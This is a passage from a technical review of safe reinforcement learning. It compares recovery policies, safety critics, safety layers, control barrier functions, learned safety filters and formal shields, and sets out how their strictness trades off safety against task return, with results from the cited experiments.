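| Task | Recorded steps before training | Steps with violations | Violations during recovery, model-free | Violations during recovery, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
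| Block extraction with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | Not tested |

In most of these tasks, the critic usually raised an alarm before the violation, but the recovery policy did not prevent it. The alarm may have come too late, since the figures count late alarms as recovery failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a human for help after an alarm. On the surgical robot, however, every violation came without an alarm, so this would not have helped.

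### How a learned safeguard becomes too cautious

The threshold is the most visible source of caution. Srinivasan and colleagues show its effect in a simulated world where a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal and a longer path goes around the pits. With a threshold of 0.2 the agent crossed the bridge, and with 0.05 it took the longer path. That path still reaches the goal, and taking it is sensible if falling into the lava is very harmful. If the bridge were the only route, a similar threshold could stop the agent from crossing it and reaching the goal.

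The discount matters just as much, because a violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has the value $\gamma_{risk}^k$. With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the critic flags an inevitable crash up to 5 steps away. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 extends this to 10 steps, raising the discount to 0.95 instead extends it to 23, and doing both extends it to 44. A longer warning gives the recovery policy more time. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's values for the navigation tasks, they found that too high a discount made the apparent danger "bleed" across the map until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

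Recovery RL also trains two safety critics and uses the higher of their estimates, to guard against underestimating the danger. Suppose an action's true value is 0.25, the threshold is 0.3, and each critic is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. One critic would wrongly reject the action half the time. Using the higher of two estimates raises this to three quarters if the errors are independent.

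The critic's false alarms can be hard to correct. The critic learns from executed actions, so if it always rejects a harmless action, the agent never gets direct evidence of its mistake. Evidence from similar actions may correct the estimate, but nothing in Recovery RL makes the agent look for it. By contrast, SQRL deliberately picks actions just below the threshold during its first phase, which helps the critic learn where the danger really begins.

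Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried to give the threshold a fixed meaning in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. Their safety critic learns from a separate safety reward, which is positive in permitted states and grows with distance from the forbidden region. The penalty for entering that region grows over the episode at the same rate as discounting shrinks it, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted positive rewards add up to at most 10, and the penalty always subtracts 10. A perfect critic would therefore give positive values inside the safe set and negative values outside it, so the right threshold would be 0.

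Real critics are imperfect, and in practice Sue and colleagues had to set the threshold much higher. They tested the filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal ran through a forbidden circle:

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Multiplier that shrinks over time | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Learned filter, threshold 67.38 | 7.08 | 100% |
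| Lagrangian method | 2.84 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

At the same level of safety, the filter achieved a higher return than the fixed penalty and the Lagrangian method. The unprotected car's result is a poor target, since that car could drive through the circle. However, raising the filter's threshold made the car safer but reduced its return.

The drawback was easier to see on a real soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The simulator that Sue and colleagues used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees. They needed a threshold of 90 to keep the limb within bounds, and they describe the result as "a very conservative filter". They also warn that the filter may cause deadlocks when the task and the safety objective conflict strongly.

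### Safeguards that relax as they learn

A fixed threshold stays just as strict even after the agent has learned a lot about its environment. Some newer methods track how uncertain their predictions are and allow more actions as that uncertainty falls.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that correcting unsafe actions one at a time can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. Its method, ActSafe, instead restricts which policies the agent can use, so it has no separate recovery policy. It learns a range of plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under all of them. If the budget is 10 and three models predict costs of 3, 5 and 12 for a new policy, ActSafe rejects it. If more data changes the predictions to 4, 5 and 6, ActSafe accepts it, although the middle prediction is still 5.

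ActSafe also collects data to settle such cases. In its first phase, it ignores the task reward and chooses, from the policies that qualify as safe, those that lead to the most uncertain predictions. The data this produces reduces the models' uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, it optimises the task reward within this larger set.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, an idealised version of the method stays within the budget in every episode and ends up close to the best policy it can safely reach. The proof requires smooth dynamics, models with reliable error bounds and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The guarantee covers only the average cost of an episode.

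On two small control tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning but ended with a lower reward than a version without the worst-case rule, which did incur them. In simulated navigation from camera images, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the other methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. In three harder versions where only reaching the goal earned a reward, it did much better than a variant that pursued the task reward from the start. Exploring to reduce uncertainty can therefore help an agent that would otherwise stay within the small region it already knows to be safe.

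Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same idea to single actions. It trains seven networks to predict the next state and treats the prediction as uncertain where they disagree. It then trains a filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the simulated agent stays safe and in states where the networks largely agree, and a penalty of 100 if either condition fails.

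For each state, the filter outputs a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. For a cart balancing a pole, for example, the action is a push between −1 (left) and 1 (right). If the filter requires a push of at least 0.2, it changes a proposed push of −0.5 to 0.2, the nearest allowed value. If the minimum is −0.8, it doesn't change the proposed push. The filter's training objective includes a term that favours looser boundaries. When the researchers removed this term, the cart's filter still worked but became more restrictive, and the agent did worse at its task.

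The filtered agent then collects real data, which improves the predictions and enlarges the familiar region. The method then trains a new filter and task policy. As in Recovery RL, the task policy learns from the actions it proposed, but here it also receives an intervention penalty equal to the size of the correction.

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on the cart, which had to reach a goal near the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten runs each. It had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods they compared it with. Its task performance was the best of the safe methods on the cart and about equal to a Lagrangian method on the walker, though an agent without a safeguard did better on both. On the cart, the initial data lay far from the goal, so the agent could reach the goal only because the familiar region grew. It reached the goal with at most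 one failure per run.

Dyna-SAuR's filter remained somewhat cautious. In a check on the cart, the predictions were accurate throughout the region that Dyna-SAuR treated as familiar, but also well beyond it, in areas the filter still kept the agent from entering. The walker performed well but stopped improving, and the researchers list the slow expansion of the familiar region in complex systems as a limitation.

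The method also needs a lot of data before it can begin. The cart needed 30,000 initial steps, but the walker needed 4,000,000 because its filter must have low uncertainty across a wide range of combinations of six joint movements. The researchers collected these steps without safety constraints and counted failures only after this stage. Falls do little harm in a simulator, but on a real walking robot the falls in this stage could outweigh those the filter later prevents.

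## Correcting unsafe actions with a safety layer

A recovery policy discards a rejected action entirely, even if slightly less speed would have made it acceptable. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead use a safety layer that makes the smallest change needed to bring the action within the limits. They had physical systems such as robots and data centre cooling in mind, and wanted to avoid any violations, even during learning.

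### From a prediction to a correction

The method needs a measurable *safety signal* $c(s)$ for each hazard, such as a temperature, and an upper limit $C$. A neural network takes the state and outputs $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. The predicted signal after the next step is:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The network learns $g$ from recorded steps by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next signal. The records can come from any controller, since each only has to show how one action changed the signal over one step. The prediction can be nonlinear in the state but is linear in the action, which makes the correction easy to compute.

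If the task policy proposes the action $\mu(s)$, the layer solves:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

A proposal that already meets the constraint passes unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable action lies where the predicted signal equals the limit. The shortest path there runs along $g$, so the answer has the form $a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda g(s)$. Putting this into $c(s) + g(s)^\top a^* = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives:

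$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. Like the multiplier in a constrained Markov decision process, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for violating the constraint, but the layer recomputes it in every state instead of adjusting it slowly during training.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit 0.9, the sensitivity 0.1 and the proposed action 1. The predicted signal is 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.95, which is 0.05 above the limit. The multiplier is 0.05/0.1² = 5, so the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The new prediction is 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is on the limit. An action of 0 would also have been safe, but the layer keeps half of the task policy's proposed action.

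When an action has several components, the layer changes only those that affect the signal. If a robot heads diagonally towards a wall, the layer reduces its speed towards the wall but doesn't change its speed along the wall, so the robot slides past instead of stopping.

Dalal and colleagues also tried a more flexible network that takes both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions, but each correction had to be found by gradient descent, which was slow and numerically unstable. Each constraint also needed its own hand-tuned weight.

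### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

The researchers tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball must stay inside an interval of length 1 in one task and a cube with sides of length 1 in the other. In two Spaceship tasks, the agent controls thrusters, so the ship keeps moving after the engines stop. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. In all four tasks, touching or crossing a boundary ends the episode.

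For each task, the researchers trained the sensitivity network, which needed only ten hidden units, on 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then trained DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with the safety layer, with a penalty near the boundaries instead, and with neither. The penalty was 1 in the Ball tasks and 1,000 in the Spaceship tasks. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and ran each set-up with ten random seeds.

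With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation for any seed or task. Every width of the penalty zone led to a significant number of violations, and the best width differed from task to task without a clear pattern. In the Ball tasks, the penalty improved on plain DDPG, but the safety layer led to higher reward and much faster learning.

Only the agents with the safety layer learned the Spaceship task. Each crash sent the other ships back to a starting area far from the target, while a ship that could not crash kept exploring until it found the target. The penalised ships did even worse than the unprotected ones. Their returns were highly negative, so they must have spent time inside the penalty zone rather than learning to avoid danger by doing nothing. The comparison varied the width of the penalty zone but not the size of the penalty, and a smaller penalty might have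 done better.

The layer worked better when the random data was more varied. When the researchers held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore a poor test of a safety layer. Collecting the data is also risky, because random actions reach the limits. Dalal and colleagues assume that a real plant has a conservative backup controller that takes over when this happens.

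### What the one-step formula leaves out

The layer looks only one step ahead. Suppose the car from the cliff example is again travelling at 20 metres per second and choosing an action every half second, and the only constraint is that its distance from the edge must not fall below zero. When the car is 20 metres from the edge, it needs 40 metres to stop, but the layer lets it hold its speed because it will still be 10 metres away at the next check. At 9.5 metres, holding speed would take it half a metre too far, so the layer brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car then reaches the edge at 18 metres per second and can't avoid going over.

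Dalal and colleagues handled inertia by manually setting stricter limits. They confined the ball to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 and started correcting the spaceship 0.05 before each wall. The ball's margin closes off 20% of the permitted space in one dimension and 49% (1 − 0.8³) in three. This did little harm because the targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8, but the agent could not have reached a target close to a wall. A fixed margin is especially wasteful when speed varies. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second but only 2.5 metres from 5 metres per second, so a margin that is safe at high speed keeps a slow car far from places it could safely visit.

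The closed-form answer also assumes that at most one constraint is active. Suppose a robot in a corner may move towards each wall at a speed of at most 0.5, and its policy proposes speeds of (1, 1). The formula corrects only the constraint with the largest multiplier, so it returns (0.5, 1) or (1, 0.5), and the robot still moves too fast towards one wall. Corners caused no trouble in the four tasks. Where they do, a designer can use a general solver or train the network to predict the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal.

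Finally, the formula assumes that an acceptable action exists. In the numerical example, a signal of 1.05 would call for an action of −1.5, which an actuator with a range from −1 to 1 cannot deliver. A similar problem arose with *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotor drones with a tilt limit of 60 degrees, when drones started much further from their path than in training. Some exceeded the limit at first, for at most three steps in a row, but stayed within it after returning. The learned filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) handles such cases with a fallback policy. It spends a fixed number of steps searching for a safe action close to the proposal and hands control to the fallback policy if it finds none.

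Even one-step predictions can be hard to learn. The layer's guarantee requires linear cost functions, according to the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023). *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) compared the layer with its own method on PointPush1, a simulated task with obstacles. After a million random steps of pretraining, the layer was no better on either reward or cost, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of training an accurate cost function. This was a single task, tested by the developers of a rival method, but it is a harder test than a ball in an empty box.

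Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, add that the nearest acceptable action may not be the best one for the task. Their alternative replaces the one-step signal with a learned estimate of long-run cost, then adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps to lower that estimate. This takes later consequences into account, but the correction can no longer be computed with a simple formula and depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

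### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a way to build foresight into the constraint itself. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. They require the rate of change of $h$ to satisfy:

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, and the simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a positive number $\gamma$. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* only if, in every state, at least one available action meets this condition.

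The safeguard then solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\gamma h(s)$$

This is a quadratic program when the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or an acceleration usually does. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, it has a closed-form solution like the one Dalal and colleagues derived. Ames and colleagues explain that a controller keeps the system in the safe set if it varies smoothly enough and always meets the condition. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, meeting the condition also brings it back.

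For the car, a suitable function is the distance $d$ to the edge minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/10$. If the car brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot h = -v + vb/5$, and the barrier condition becomes:

$$b \ge 5\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

At 50 metres from the edge and 20 metres per second, $h$ is 10. With $\gamma = 1$, the car must brake at 2.5, half of its full braking power. Full braking meets the condition whenever $h$ is at least zero, so from inside the safe set an acceptable action always exists. The choice of $\gamma$ determines when braking starts:

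| $\gamma$ | Distance at which a car holding 20 m/s must start braking | Braking required at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 | 44 m | None |

The car needs only 40 metres to stop, so any distance beyond that is extra margin. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe larger values of $\gamma$ as less restrictive but more myopic. A real car that reacts late or brakes worse than expected needs some of the margin that a smaller $\gamma$ provides. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives an older condition that doesn't allow $h$ to fall anywhere, and Ames and colleagues reject it as overly strong. Under that condition, the car would have to brake at full power even a kilometre from the cliff.

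In discrete time, the usual condition is $h(s') \ge (1-\beta)h(s)$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so $h$ may lose at most a fraction $\beta$ of its value in one step. With $\beta = 1$, this becomes Dalal and colleagues' rule that the next signal must not exceed the limit. In their numerical example, $h$ is the limit minus the current signal, 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. With $\beta = 0.5$, the signal may rise only to 0.875, and the corrected action is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

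A barrier function provides foresight only if the designer builds the system's physical limits into $h$. If $h$ is only the distance to the edge, braking does not appear in $\dot h$, because it changes the car's speed first and the distance later. Choi and colleagues describe the standard extension, which applies a second barrier condition to $\dot h + \gamma h$. This handles inertia, but it does not check that the brakes are strong enough. The journal paper *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) dealt with that problem for adaptive cruise control, where the car ahead varies its speed and the available force is limited.

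In the FAITH experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when the barrier ignores such a limit. In one, an agent controlled the acceleration of a point and earned more reward the closer the point came to targets outside the permitted region. A policy trained with an exact barrier always stayed safe when it started from a state where safety was possible, and its return of −219.40 almost equalled the best possible safe return, −219.37. A barrier that ignored the acceleration limit was too cautious when $\gamma$ was 0.5, with 99.95% of episodes safe but a return of only −241.39. When $\gamma$ was 3, no episode was safe.

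### What barrier layers cost in practice

Zhang and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on their simulated humanoid. The barrier used a simplified model of the robot's movement and corrected the commanded walking velocity. Each row covers 4,096 episodes:

| Safeguard | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 5$ | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 1$ | 99.71% | 2,362 |
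| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 0$ | 99.95% | 2,094 |

Reducing $\gamma$ from 5 to 1 cut the number of unsafe episodes from about 213 to 12 and barely lowered the return. Reducing it further to 0.1 prevented about 10 more unsafe episodes but lowered the return by 8%. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0 lowered the return again without improving safety. A designer who tested only the strictest setting would see excellent safety but not how much return was lost unnecessarily.

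*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) applies the discrete-time condition to a simulated drone that flies through mazes using laser range measurements. The drone's policy learned by imitating an expert controller, not from rewards. At each time step, the acceleration had to lie inside an ellipse. The layer starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the policy's proposed acceleration in ten steps. Each step ends inside the ellipse, so the layer can stop after any of them and still return an acceptable action.

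Before training, every drone flight without the layer hit a wall. With the layer, no flight hit a wall, but none reached the goal either, because a safety layer cannot make up for a policy's lack of skill. After training on 10,000 examples without the layer, the policy reached the goal in 90 of 108 flights through narrow mazes and hit no walls. Adding the layer reduced the number of flights that reached the goal to 60, and at one bend the layer stopped the drone. With 20,000 examples, adding the layer raised the number from 90 to 102.

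On another 72 mazes, the policy trained on the smallest data set hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. The layer prevented all 18 collisions but reduced the total number of arrivals. Even for policies trained on the full data set of about 83,000 examples, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals. Findeisen and colleagues point out that a correction does not always mean a collision was imminent, because the ellipse excludes some safe accelerations. Their guarantee covers only the predicted motion, and gusts pushed some drones out of the region the layer was meant to keep them in.

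Choi and colleagues warn that a barrier filter can keep the constrained quantity within its limit while another part of the system's state grows without bound, even if that part would have stayed bounded without the filter. Designers therefore need to monitor the whole state, not only the constrained quantity.

### Filters trained by reward

If a designer has neither a suitable $h$ nor a reliable model, reinforcement learning can train the filter, as in the work of Sue and colleagues and in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR). Dyna-SAuR's filter makes the same kind of correction as Dalal and colleagues' layer, but it learns its boundary from long-run safety rather than a one-step prediction. Its training also gives extra weight to simulated episodes with high task returns, because an overly strict filter would do the most damage there.

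Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, spell out the incentives in detail. Their filter receives the state and a proposal $a$, outputs an action $\tilde a$, and earns a reward with five parts:

- It loses $k_1$ for violating a constraint.
- It loses $k_2\|\tilde a - a\|^2$ for changing the proposal.
- It gains $k_3$ if the change is very small.
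- It gains $k_4$ for every step it survives.
- It loses $k_5$ if a severe violation ends the episode early.

The first two weights largely determine how cautious the filter becomes. Suppose $k_1$ is 10, $k_2$ is 1 and the filter can prevent a violation by changing the action by 0.5. The change adds a penalty of 0.25, so, ignoring the other terms, it is worth making whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 2.5%. If the designer raises $k_1$ to 100, that threshold falls to 0.25%, and the filter will alter many proposals that would have been harmless. This is the same break-even calculation as for a crash penalty, but the excess caution is now in the filter.

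The deduction for changing the proposal discourages intervention, but it depends on the size of the change, not the harm to the task. A small change that makes a robot miss a doorway is penalised less than a large change that makes no difference. Penalties can also have another side effect. If more of them are likely, the filter can earn a higher total reward by ending the episode quickly, which Yin and colleagues call "suicide" behaviour. The last two parts of the reward counter this with a reward for surviving and a penalty for ending early.

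Their filter is a quadratic program whose constraints it learns by trial and error. This structure allows the designer to check safety by searching all states in a chosen safe set, and all possible proposed actions, for a case in which the filtered action would take the system out of the set. If there is none, the filter is proven to keep the system in the set forever. The proof applies to linear dynamics and requires the designer to know them, so it needs a model even though the filter can learn without one. It also assumes that the program is solved exactly, whereas in tests about ten solver iterations were enough for good results.

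Yin and colleagues compared the learned filter with a predictive filter based on a model. In each test, a conventional controller made the proposals, with random noise added. A higher noise level means a larger average error. The correction column adds up the squared changes to the proposals:

| Test | Steps in violation, no filter | Steps in violation, model-based | Correction, model-based | Steps in violation, learned | Correction, learned |
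|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, noise 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 174.76 | 0% | 164.10 |
| Balancing a pole, noise 8 | 85.31% | No solution | No solution | 0% | 402.90 |
| Moving cart with pole, noise 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 693.18 | 0% | 189.25 |
| Water tanks, noise 1 | 41.02% | 0% | 3.96 | 0% | 15.47 |
| Water tanks, noise 5 | 49.14% | 0% | 9.26 | 0% | 25.27 |

On the cart and pole, the model-based filter used a simplified linear model of a nonlinear system, and it sometimes made matters worse or found no acceptable action. The learned filter had no violations there. In the water-tank tests, which used linear dynamics, both filters prevented every violation, but the learned one changed the proposed actions about three to four times as much by this measure. The tank results suggest that a filter based on a good model interferes less, although Yin and colleagues list minimal intervention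 among the advantages of their method.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much such weights matter by varying the largest weight that FAITH's filter places on predicted harm. A quarter of the standard value made almost every episode unsafe in the point-mass task and about 5% unsafe in a simulated driving task. The standard value and twice that value both kept every episode safe, but doubling it lowered the return by less than 1% in the first task and about 7% in the second. With only three training runs per setting, the 7% could be due to chance. In these two tasks, cutting the weight to a quarter did much more harm than doubling it.

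## Building a shield from a formal model

A program derives a basic shield's limits from a written rule and a finite model of the environment, so unlike a learned filter, the shield has no weights that a designer must tune to set how strict it is. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out how to build a shield for an agent that is still learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

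### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

The designer first writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that adds statements about time to "and", "or" and "not". The letter G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires the level of a tank to stay below 100. The method accepts only *safety rules*, such as "the tank never overflows", where every violation happens after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is not a safety rule, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still get there. A shield can therefore forbid accidents, but it cannot require the agent to make progress unless the rule includes a deadline.

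The designer also supplies the finite model, called an *abstraction*, which does not include the probability of each outcome. It can also leave out details that do not affect the rule, but it must include every relevant outcome that could occur in the real environment.

A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes in the abstraction, and the agent loses as soon as it breaks the rule. To solve the game, the program starts with the set of states where the agent has not yet lost. It removes any state where the environment can leave the agent without an action that is certain to keep it in the set. Removing states can make others losing, so the program repeats this step until there are none left to remove.

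The states that remain form the *winning region*, which is the safe set when any outcome in the abstraction may occur. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, whether the valve is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the agent isn't told how, so it has to learn which levels need less energy.

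Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the agent wants to open the valve. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out, so the level reaches 94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which breaks the rule that it must stay below 100. Starting from 93 litres, the worst case is 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve only when the level is above 93. A one-step check like Dalal and colleagues' safety layer would allow opening it at 94.

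The lower limit follows in the same way. When the valve closes, no water flows in for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can flow out. A tank with 3 litres could run dry, but one with 4 would still have at least 1 litre left, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits, the agent can switch the valve freely, as long as it holds each setting for three seconds. The game for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

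### Shields before and after the agent

A designer can use a *preemptive* shield, which masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or a *post-posed* shield, which replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A post-posed shield also works for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

With a post-posed shield, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and picks a substitute only if all of them are unsafe, which leaves more of the decision to the agent.

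Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary environment also converge behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form a new environment of the same kind. For this to hold, the agent must observe whatever the shield keeps track of. In the water tank, for example, the agent may open the valve at 50 litres if the valve has been closed for five seconds, but not if it has been closed for one. If the agent observed only the level, opening the valve would seem to work at some times and not at others. A post-posed shield must also choose its substitute actions by a fixed rule.

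### What the learning experiments found

The researchers tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls. The smaller grid also had bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on one for more than two steps in a row. The larger grid had a moving opponent. Only the robots without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster.

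In the smaller grid world, the researchers also trained a robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions and no shield. It did not reach the maximum reward, but a shielded robot and an unshielded robot without the large penalty both did. This supports the case against heavy penalties, but it comes from one small task, and the researchers do not report whether the robot stood still or took a longer route. In the larger grid world, the only robot to find the best path ranked three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected its proposals.

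The car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough to prevent every crash, and the shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine. The rules required it to surface before its oxygen ran out, and forbade it from surfacing without rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shield enforced both rules without changing the agent's score. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all learned the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

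### Minimum interference depends on the model

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have *minimum interference*, meaning that they forbid an action only when it could endanger safety. For every forbidden action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far in which the action might lead to a violation, however well the agent behaves afterwards. No shield with the same abstraction could allow the action and still guarantee safety. But the real environment may be much less dangerous than the one in the proof.

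Even the water tank's shield is slightly too strict. Its abstraction has a single label for all levels above 99 litres, so it must treat them all as overflows. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 93.5 litres, although the level could not rise above 99.5.

A shield built from a coarser abstraction can forbid far more. Suppose the abstraction records only the level's ten-litre band, such as 70 to 79 or 80 to 89. If the level is in the 70s when the valve opens, one second of inflow might raise it into the 80s. Because the abstraction doesn't record how far into the 80s the level is, the shield must allow for a rise into the 90s a second later and an overflow a second after that. It therefore forbids opening the valve at 70 litres, although the real level could rise only to 76. The shield still meets the definition of minimum interference, but it keeps the agent out of a large part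 of the tank's useful range.

An abstraction that leaves out a real danger has the opposite effect. In the game, any behaviour that does not fit the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, so the shield does not prepare for it. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

### Replacing certainty with a tolerated risk

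In many environments, every useful action carries some small risk, so a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe blocks nearly everything. A *probabilistic shield* uses a model that includes the probability of each outcome, and allows actions whose risk is low enough.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, use a relative limit, which they took from earlier work by Jansen and colleagues. For each action $a$, a program computes $p(a)$, the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. If $p_{min}$ is the risk of the safest action, the shield allows $a$ when:

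$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{min}$$

Here $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield stricter. Suppose the safest corridor has a 2% risk. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield also allows corridors with a risk of up to 4%, and with $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. But the same $\delta$ can be strict in one place and lax in another. If the safest corridor has no risk, the shield blocks even a one-in-a-million risk elsewhere. If the safest has a 30% risk, $\delta = 0.5$ allows a risk of 60%.

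Computing these probabilities for every state in advance takes a long time. For a game with a similar map, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to look ten steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the risks at the next junction while the agent travels along the corridor towards it. If another player moves in the meantime, the program can update the risks, which may make the shield looser or stricter.

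They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating five apples first and loses if it collides with something. Looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the learning snake never lost through a collision, and after training it won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% without a shield. The shield did not stop the snake from pursuing its apples, but they did not compare strict and loose values of $\delta$.

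### What a stricter shield costs

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares shields that look different numbers of steps ahead. Each shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk of a violation at 5% or less over that number of steps. A longer lookahead makes the shield stricter because it also counts later dangers.

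In one task, Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follows it for 100 steps. In another, Gravity, it earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit. The table shows average results for the final policies over 100 training runs:

| Steps of lookahead | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes |
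|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In Gravity, increasing the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps prevented only a few more unsafe episodes but eliminated most of the remaining reward. In Crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer and the safe one when it was 100 or more. A reader can therefore tell little from a nominal 5% limit about how strict a shield is unless the designer also states the lookahead.

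### Limiting the total risk

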